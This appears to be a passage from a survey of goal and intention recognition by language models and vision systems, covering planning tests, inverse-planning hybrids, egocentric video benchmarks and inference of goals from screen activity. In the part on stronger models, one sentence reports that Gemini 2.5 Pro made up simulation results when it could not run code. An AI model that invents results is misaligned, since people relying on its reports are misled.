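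The prompt also didn't warn that actions might be missing. If a model receives only the action of stacking block D on block E and takes the list as complete, it will find the action impossible, because the agent must have picked up D first. GPT-OSS usually ignored such gaps, but in one problem it concluded that it could not infer anything and gave every goal the same score. Qwen sometimes called the sequence impossible and stopped. The lack of a warning may have lowered the scores at every level except 100%, where no actions were missing. Even at that level, GPT-4o recognised only 41% of the goals in Blocks World.

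Gusmão and colleagues support their conclusion with the models' explanations, which often contradicted the scores. For instance, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate mentioned a certain block when several did. The models wrote these explanations after scoring, so the explanations are poor evidence of how the models reached their scores. GPT-4o's tendency to favour the first goal on the list is a more useful finding, because a goal's position has nothing to do with the agent's actions. The researchers leave open whether the models would do better if they reasoned before scoring.

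### Planning, with and without familiar names

Language models have recently become good at planning itself. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. A separate program checked every plan, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

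The researchers also made a disguised version of each problem by replacing every meaningful name with a random string, so that "drive" might become "xqf7". This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but it removes any help a language model gets from having been trained on text about trucks and cities.

| | Solved with normal names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
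| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's lead depended on the type of problem. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the best planner solved 31. Of the problems about planetary rovers, it solved only 16, while the best planner solved 34. Gemini also needed far more computing power.

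Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocks World, from their structure, and its training data may have included similar problems. In the other four domains, which it never identified, it solved 141 problems with normal names and 134 with disguised ones. Familiar names and remembered domains therefore explain little of Gemini's success, though the performance of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 depended heavily on names.

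These results do not establish that recognition is harder for language models than planning, although Gusmão and colleagues write that GPT-5.4 collapses at recognition. The planning prompt included two worked examples and a list of common mistakes, and Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one problem. GPT-5.4 wrote about a fiftieth of that when recognising goals. A model that can write a valid 200-step plan should be able to follow someone else's 15-step plan if it has enough tokens to reason with. Gusmão and colleagues did not test disguised names, so it is unclear how far GPT-OSS's good results depended on familiar words.

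### When there is no list of goals

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the leading models released since May 2026. The newest results come from smaller open models on a harder version of the problem, in which a person has told a machine only some of her goals (*Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026). For example, she asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from her current account, and she is charged an overdraft fee.

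Sikes and Sreedharan built 500 such problems in five planning domains. Each model received the goals the person had stated, the plan she expected, and a description of the world that included her false beliefs. The model had to name all of her goals and no others, without a list of candidates.

Qwen3.5-27B did best. On planetary rover problems it named 88% of the individual goals, but its complete answer was right in only 52% of the problems it finished. On satellite problems, the share of completely correct answers fell to 12%. Gemma-4-26B ranged from 4% to 31%. These figures are not comparable with those of Gusmão and colleagues, because naming several goals exactly is much harder than choosing one from a list.

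A person in the machine's position would probably ask questions, but none of the models did so until the researchers told them to. A second language model with access to the goals then answered. When the final request was worded the same way, Gemma's score in Blocks World rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's score with the rovers fell from 52% to 37%. After Qwen asked questions, 36% of its answers included goals the person did not have, compared with 11% before. Some of the second model's replies were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how much a real person's answers would help.

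### Language models combined with inverse planning

Inverse planning depends on predicting what somebody with a given goal would do, and language models have had trouble with this. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that the models can correctly answer questions about what people know and believe, but struggle to predict what those people will do. The researchers suspected that the models had the right knowledge but failed to connect it. Training a model to write a short rule linking each inference to the next raised its average accuracy by 7.2% compared with free-form reasoning.

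Another remedy is to let a language model supply the knowledge and have a separate program do the Bayesian calculation. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used this approach in an assistant called CLIPS. A person and the assistant move around a maze where coloured keys open doors, and the person wants one of four gems. She might say, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS works as follows:

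1. For each gem, a planner works out what the person and the assistant should do together to get it.
2. The program calculates how probable the person's moves so far would be under that joint plan, assuming that she prefers cheaper actions.
3. A language model estimates how probable her words would be if she were asking for a step in that plan.
4. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | moves, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(moves | plan) × P(words | plan)

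5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that she may have.

Her words narrow the choice to the red keys, and her moves suggest which gem she wants and so which red key she needs. CLIPS does not count the assistant's own moves as evidence, for the same reason that Goldman and colleagues' recogniser ignored a bowl that the robot had fetched. Otherwise an assistant that had been standing still might infer that the person had chosen a goal she needed no help with.

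The researchers compared CLIPS with 100 people, with versions of itself that used only part of the evidence, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, moves only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

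GPT-4V scored barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Much of the gap between it and CLIPS may come from vision, because GPT-4V had to read the maze from a picture of the final moment, while CLIPS received an exact description. Comparing CLIPS with its partial versions is more informative, because they all worked from the same description. This comparison shows that words and moves together reveal much more about the goal than either does alone.

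CLIPS's inference builds on a method from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The method assumes people plan as they go, so it can infer a goal from an attempt that fails or doubles back. Both systems still require a model of the domain, and CLIPS also checks every possible goal, which is easy when there are only four gems.

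When there are more possible goals, a program needs a way to generate plausible ones. Nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words, according to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024). The paper's method uses the agent's past actions to suggest candidates. If the agent has put N on top of G, a simple model of letter sequences can propose "song", and inverse planning then checks only the proposals. This is quick, but it works only if the true goal is among the proposals.

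### Letting the language model do more

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, removed the hand-written domain model as well. Their program answers questions about people in stories, and a language model carries out most of the steps:

1. It extracts the situation, actions and remarks from the story.
2. It decides which mental states matter for the question, such as a goal or a belief, and proposes a few possibilities for each.
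3. It estimates the separate probabilities, for instance how likely Alice is to open the fridge if she wants milk and believes there is some inside.
4. A program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is still uncertain, the program adds another mental state or an earlier moment from the story and tries again.

Each added mental state carries a small penalty, so the program adds one only if it improves the clarity of the answer enough to outweigh it. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her seeing, and she starts arranging them. The first model left out her actions and gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were still fresh. The program therefore added her goal and her use of the roses, which is good evidence of what she believed.

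Across five sets of questions, AutoToM was right 80.9% of the time and GPT-4o alone 63.4%. AutoToM used the same GPT-4o for its estimates, so the improvement came from how the program organised them. The gain was largest on a test with long descriptions of household activity, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. However, AutoToM called GPT-4o many times per question, and the researchers did not compare it with a model that reasons at length. They also found that GPT-4o's probabilities could be inaccurate when several possibilities were similar, as cereal and porridge might be.

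A language model can instead write the domain model and leave all the probabilities to a planner. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) did this for situations described in words. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to simple pictures with a system called LIRAS. If the instructions explain that each key opens a door of a different colour, the language model writes that rule into the domain model. LIRAS matched people's judgements more closely than GPT-4o or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did. When the researchers kept the domain model but had the small language model infer the answer itself, the match was significantly worse. This is good evidence for doing inference separately when the language model is small, but the mazes and maps came mostly from psychology experiments that inverse planning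 was already known to explain well.

These systems mostly keep the assumption that people choose efficient actions, so Alice's trips to the pantry for coffee would still mislead them. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a method that could represent such a habit directly. A language model writes several short programs that might describe the agent's behaviour, such as "go to the pantry, take the coffee, return to the machine". Each program predicts one action at a time, and ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With five possible actions and ε at 0.1, a program that predicts three actions correctly has a likelihood of 0.9³ = 0.73, while one that gets a single action wrong has 0.9² × 0.025 = 0.02. Bayes' rule therefore soon assigns more probability to the pantry program, though a program can predict Alice's movements without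 identifying what she wants.

In August 2026, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues reported a trial with a real robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. A person and the robot built a structure from coloured pieces, and each knew only how it should look from their own side. For each view the person might have, a language model predicted what she would do, then compared the predictions with her actual moves. Teams finished in fewer steps with this inference than without it, and people trusted the robot more. But only five people took part, all of them graduate students, so the result suggests little more than that the method can work outside a simulation.

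Stronger models may be able to build the separate calculation themselves. On a harder problem in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the right probabilistic model and recognised that it could not solve it exactly. It made up simulation results when it could not run code, but with code execution it wrote a correct simulation and reached essentially the right posterior.

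## Inferring goals from video and screen activity

The language models that recognised goals in stories and planning problems received actions already written as words, whereas smart glasses and phones record images, sound and taps. Work on such recordings began with the narrower task of predicting a cook's next action and only later turned to inferring what the person wants.

### Predicting a cook's next action

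Action anticipation means predicting an action in a video before it happens. Dima Damen and colleagues made it a standard test in 2018 with EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos that people recorded with head-mounted cameras while cooking. The first version has 55 hours of video and 2,513 kinds of action, according to *Action-Guided Attention for Video Action Anticipation* (2026). A later version, EPIC-Kitchens-100, has 100 hours from 45 kitchens, and each label combines one of 97 verbs with one of 300 nouns, as in "open fridge".

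Each clip in this test ends one second before the action starts, whereas a Kinetics clip shows the action to be named. The system makes five guesses because several actions may be plausible. For each kind of action, researchers calculate how often the right answer is among the five, then average the results, so rare actions count as much as common ones. Suppose the test contains only 100 fridge openings and two mango peelings, and a system gets 90 of the openings right but neither of the peelings. It is right 88% of the time but scores 45%, the average of 90% and 0%.

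Ego4D, which Kristen Grauman and colleagues released in 2022, has 3,670 hours of first-person video from 923 people. In its short-term task, a system must draw a box around the object the person will touch next, name the object and the action, and predict the time until contact. On the strictest measure, a prediction counts only if the box, object, action and time are all right. In the long-term task, the system must predict a sequence of future actions.

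The table gives scores on EPIC-Kitchens-100 in per cent. A system usually gets the verb or the noun right more often than both together.

| System | Year | Verb | Noun | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InAViT | 2024 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 25.8 |
| PlausiVL | 2024 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 27.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | 63.6 | 57.1 | 39.7 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 2026 | 63.6 | 56.2 | 38.4 |
| VANE | 2026 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

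Researchers designed the two systems from 2024 specifically for anticipation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a general video network that beat both of them. It works as follows:

1. During training, a program hides parts of a video. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a predictor uses these to predict the lists for the hidden parts. This step needs no labels, and the network does not have to reproduce every pixel.
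2. For anticipation, the researchers keep the weights of both parts fixed. The encoder receives 32 frames, which cover four seconds, and the predictor estimates the list for a frame one second after the clip ends.
3. A small additional network receives both results and gives every verb, noun and action a score. Only this network trains on the EPIC-Kitchens labels.

Size helped. A version with 300 million weights scored 32.7%, one with a billion scored 38.0%, and sharper pictures raised that to 39.7%.

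*Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the first step. Its network, VANE, has to predict each frame from earlier frames only, while V-JEPA 2 can fill a gap using frames from before and after it. VANE beat V-JEPA 2 by 10.5 points on nouns but only 2.1 on verbs, so it mostly got better at predicting which object the cook would use, possibly because its training targets came from a network for still pictures, which show objects well but not movement.

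These scores come from a validation set with public answers. A yearly competition uses a separate test set with hidden answers, and scores there are much lower. *JFAA* (2026) describes the 2026 winner, which scored 27.95%. *TAP-JEPA* (Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the runner-up, which scored 27.91%. Both teams used V-JEPA 2.1 with fixed weights, and Wang and Xu also trained on most of the validation set and combined the predictions of eight small networks. An entry based on InAViT scored 23.75%. V-JEPA 2.1 led InAViT by almost 13 points on the validation set, but the systems built on it led by only about four on the hidden test. The two sets contain different clips, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but progress since 2024 was probably smaller than the table suggests.

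*VISTA* (2026) describes the system that won the 2026 competition on Ego4D's short-term task. That system also used the V-JEPA 2.1 video network, combined with a program that locates objects in still pictures.

All these results concern the very near future. V-JEPA 2 becomes less accurate when predicting actions more than a second away. *VL-JEPA* (2025) reports that a related network trained with language had an advantage at longer intervals.

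### Why the next action is not the goal

Predicting the next action is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing the goal. In one of Wang and Xu's examples, a hand moves towards a refrigerator handle, and their system correctly predicts "open fridge". That prediction would not be enough to infer what Alice wanted for breakfast. The system also receives only four seconds of video, so it would miss a bowl she had taken out a minute earlier.

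Conversely, an observer who knows that Alice wants coffee, juice and cereal cannot be sure which she will start with. In another of Wang and Xu's clips, an onion is in view and the system predicts "take onion", but the cook cuts the onion instead. Somebody who knew the recipe could have made the same mistake. *V-JEPA 2* describes a clip where the right answer was "wash sink", although turning on the water would have made sense too.

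The two tasks are still related, because inverse planning requires the probability of each action for a given goal, and an anticipation network could supply that probability if it received the goal as an input. But the EPIC-Kitchens labels describe actions, not goals, so they are not enough to train such a network.

### Goals for smart glasses

Meta directly tested goal inference from video in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The aim was an assistant in smart glasses that works out what its wearer needs before being asked. The test, WAGIBench, has 29 hours of video in 3,477 recordings by 348 participants.

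"Goal" here means only what the wearer wants the assistant to do. In one of the 165 scripts, a participant puts something in the recycling bin and has another item of her choice in front of her. If that item is styrofoam, the right answer is to search for whether styrofoam can go in the recycling. About two thirds of the goals are searches. Others include setting a timer, sending a message and adding something to a shopping list.

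Models received four kinds of context with each recording:

| Context | Form | Example of a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Video from the glasses | The wearer looks at an empty box of an ingredient |
| Audio | A transcript of speech | The wearer mentions looking for his keys |
| Digital | The contents of seven apps, such as a calendar and messages | Somebody has sent a message asking whether Rosie has been fed |
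| Longitudinal | Written summaries of up to five earlier recordings by the same person | The wearer followed a stretching routine after an earlier workout |

A language model wrote the contents of the apps, partly to protect privacy. The app contents included a useful clue for 856 recordings, and the earlier recordings included one for 535. For the rest, this material was only a distraction.

Veerabadran and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test in which the model had to pick the right goal from four options, three of them taken from other recordings. The wrong options were similar to the right one in one set of questions and dissimilar in another. For example, if the wearer wanted to search for how to train a dog to sit, a similar option might be a search for uplifting dog videos.

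When the options were similar, people chose the right goal 93% of the time and the best model 84%, so people made fewer than half as many mistakes. When the options were dissimilar, people scored 97% and the model 91%. The comparison used only recordings where sight and sound were enough to identify the goal and annotators had agreed closely about what happened. It did not test how well people would do with a stranger's calendar and a week of old recordings.

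In the second method, the model stated a goal in its own words. Another language model, which had the right goal and the clues from the script, scored the answer 1 for very relevant, 0.5 for borderline or 0 for irrelevant. To check this judge, the researchers had people watch the videos and rate the same answers. When comparing two answers to the same video, the judge agreed with a person 76.8% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a human rater, though human raters often disagreed.

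| Model | Multiple choice | Average score for a stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 billion weights | 44% | 0.21 |
| InternVL, 8 billion | 67% | 0.35 |
| InternVL, 78 billion | 87% | 0.49 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 72% | 0.25 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 78% | 0.40 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 88% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 43% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.55 |

Veerabadran and colleagues summarise GPT-4.1's result as models producing relevant goals only 55% of the time. That figure is an average that includes half marks, so the share of very relevant answers could be lower than 55%, and the share that were at least borderline could be higher.

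Within each family, larger models were better both at choosing the right goal from a list and at stating it themselves. But multiple-choice scores hide large differences between models. The smallest Qwen model chose the right goal 72% of the time but was poor at stating one. Llama did much worse than that model on multiple choice but better at stating a goal. Stating a goal is closer to the real task, because an assistant in a pair of glasses has no list to choose from.

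Each extra kind of context raised scores when it contained a clue, by up to 30 percentage points for stated goals. Speech helped most. The apps and earlier recordings helped less, apparently because most of their contents were irrelevant. Supplying only the relevant parts raised scores by up to 12 more points for the apps and up to 5.6 for the earlier recordings. Large models performed well with all four kinds at once, but irrelevant material made the smaller ones less accurate. This is a problem for smart glasses, which can use only small models unless they send the wearer's video elsewhere for processing.

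The scripts make the right answers unusually certain, but they make the task easier than it would be in real life. Participants knew which clues to provide. Annotators marked the part of each recording that followed the script, and the researchers discarded the rest, which reduced 155 hours of acceptable video to 29. The remaining clips last 30 seconds on average. A real assistant would have to find those 30 seconds itself and recognise when the wearer wants nothing. WAGIBench has no cases of the wearer wanting nothing, because Veerabadran and colleagues assumed that the wearer always starts the interaction.

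GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and no scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to be public. The 55% is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried another way of obtaining labels in *EgoTL*. Fifty volunteers wore cameras while doing more than 100 kinds of household task, and said what they were about to do before each action. A volunteer might say that a chair is in her way, so she will move it before going on. Someone describing the video afterwards would probably write only that she moved the chair and walked on. The method records purposes that a viewer would have to guess, though speaking aloud may change what people do. The researchers told the volunteers to include at least one unexpected obstacle, so part of the behaviour was still staged.

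### Long activities

To know which steps remain in a long activity, a recogniser must keep track of what has changed. *EXPLORE-Bench* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,157 real first-person videos of activities such as cooking and repairing a bicycle. Models received a picture of the starting scene and a written list of small actions, 113 on average, instead of the video, and had to describe the final scene.

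A program compared each description with a detailed record of the final scene. The score was 25% for mentioning the right objects, 35% for describing them correctly, and 40% for getting the relations between them right. The table gives scores out of 100 on a sample of 100 videos that people also attempted.

| | 11–99 actions | 100–199 | 200–694 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.6 | 57.9 | 51.5 | 59.1 |
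| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 53.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.2 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.4 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 48.8 |

People probably scored only 59 because a typical scene contains more than 20 objects and few people would describe them all. Their lead over the best model was smallest on the longest lists, but the sample included only 11 such lists.

Giving Qwen ten actions at a time and having it describe the scene after each batch raised its score on all the longest lists from 48.0 to 51.4, but required much more computing. GPT-5.4 had similar trouble keeping track of stacked blocks.

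The gap was wider for 20 extra videos that ended with something wrong, such as a tap left running. People scored 4.65 out of 5 for describing the problem, and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 3.10. A household helper would need to notice such problems whether or not it knew the person's goal.

Some evidence about goals, such as a person's habits, builds up over days. *EGOMEMREASON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 multiple-choice questions about week-long video recordings, including where a person is most likely to go after lunch. Each question requires evidence from an average of five separate stretches of video. The best of 17 systems, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered 39.6% correctly. Most of the questions are about objects and past events rather than habits, so this score is only indirect evidence of how well the systems learn a person's routines.

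### Goals from taps and pages

Screen activity is easier to interpret than video of a kitchen, because a phone can record exactly what its user pressed. In the 1990s, Microsoft's Lumiere project used records of users' actions to estimate what help they needed. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google, 2024) had models write a full description of the user's goal instead of choosing one from a list.

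Berkovitch and colleagues reused datasets that other researchers had built to train programs that operate websites and phones. Those researchers had given people tasks and recorded each attempt as a series of screenshots and actions. Berkovitch and colleagues reversed the datasets by giving models the recordings and having them work out the task.

They also needed a rule for when two descriptions mean the same thing. One goal "satisfies" another if every reasonable way of achieving the first also achieves the second. Buying a ticket for the earliest train to Edinburgh satisfies the goal of buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, but the reverse isn't true. Two descriptions match only if each satisfies the other.

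| Descriptions that matched the original task | Websites | Android phones |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

GPT-4 often described the steps taken instead of their purpose, with answers that began "Navigate". Gemini tended to identify the purpose correctly but get a date, number or place wrong.

Some errors were unavoidable. In one recording, a user booked the cheapest truck on the page, which was also the only one with 12-inch wheels. Both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck, but the task had specified the wheels. On phones, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the original task only 76% of the time. So when they were wrong, they usually made the same inference, which suggests that the recording pointed to the wrong goal. For example, if the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and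 it was already on, the user appeared only to be checking the settings.

The recordings showed complete, successful attempts, so the test did not measure whether a system could recognise a goal before the task was finished. The users were also doing tasks that someone else had set. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead drew on 90 people's ordinary phone use over two months in 2024. When participants switched apps, the phone prompted them to state briefly what they were trying to do. A recogniser has to divide this continuous record into separate goals and name each one.

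The researchers used language models to generate more users and behaviour, expanding the collection to 72,511 goals and over 700,000 actions. Training on it raised a model's score by 32 points for recognising goals and by about 10 for predicting the next goal. These gains show that the examples were useful, but because the collection mixes real and generated behaviour, they don't show how well the trained model would do on real users alone.

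For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 67.5 hours of 54 beginners working on open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop and Excel. The labels came from the beginners' spoken explanations of their thoughts, but the models received only the screen recordings. In the recordings alone, pressing "undo" repeatedly might mean that a user is confused or that she is carefully comparing two versions.

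The best results from eight models were 44.6% for identifying which of nine states a user was in, such as exploring or frustrated, and 55.0% for predicting whether the user needed help and what kind. When given the user's state and immediate goal, the weakest model improved by 50.2 points at predicting help. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the user was doing and why, rather than in choosing suitable help.

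### Turning pictures into text first

Few of these systems are strictly end-to-end. V-JEPA 2 and VANE use no intermediate text, but they predict actions rather than goals, and only a small part of each system trains on the task. *UI-JEPA* (2024) comes closer. One network turns a video of a phone's screen into lists of numbers, and a language model turns these directly into a description of the user's goal.

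| System or test | What the model that gives the answer receives |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 and VANE | Numbers computed from video |
| *UI-JEPA* | Numbers computed from a screen video |
| *GUIDE* | Screen video |
| WAGIBench | Video, with speech, apps and earlier recordings as text |
| Berkovitch and colleagues | Screenshots and the user's actions |
| *EXPLORE-Bench* | One picture and a written list of actions |
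| *Act2Intention* | Written descriptions of actions |

Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, compared the two approaches directly at Google. They wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that private screenshots would not have to leave it. Their two-stage method works as follows:

1. A small model summarises each step in words, using its screenshot and action and those of the steps before and after. It lists what matters on the screen and what the user did. If it also guesses at the user's purpose, it puts the guess in a separate field, which the program deletes.
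2. A second small model receives all the summaries and writes the overall goal. It has trained on examples with known goals.

In early trials, the second model made up details. If the real goal was a hotel room for two adults but the summaries left out the number of guests, training rewarded the model for guessing the number. The researchers fixed this by removing any details from the training answers that were missing from the summaries.

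To score an answer, a language model splits the real and predicted goals into separate facts, such as "book a flight" and "on Friday". The score, called F1, is high only if the prediction includes most of the true facts and adds few false ones.

| Method | Websites | Android phones |
|---|---|---|
| Small Gemini, reasoning step by step | 0.659 | 0.594 |
| Small Gemini, trained end-to-end | 0.653 | 0.611 |
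| Small Gemini, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Large Gemini, reasoning step by step | 0.730 | 0.634 |

On websites, the two-stage method let the small model outperform a much larger one. On phones the gain was small, partly because the original labels contained errors. Experts wrote new descriptions of the goal for 100 phone recordings. Measured against these, the two-stage score rose from 0.596 to 0.701, while the end-to-end score rose only from 0.565 to 0.590. The end-to-end model had apparently learned to reproduce errors in the original labels, whereas the two-stage method had removed some of those errors from its training answers. The difference between the methods therefore reflects cleaner training labels as well as the use of text.

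Describing activity in text also loses information. Cohen and colleagues found that the summaries left out 16% of the facts in the real goals, and the second stage then dropped 18% of those that remained. In WAGIBench, a judge given only a written description of the video agreed with human raters 63% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a judge given the correct goal and the script's clues.

Summaries suit small models that cannot handle a long series of screenshots at once, but they require two to three times as much computing as giving the same model everything together. Cohen and colleagues could not test their method against UI-JEPA because its code was unavailable and its data licence did not allow them to use the data.
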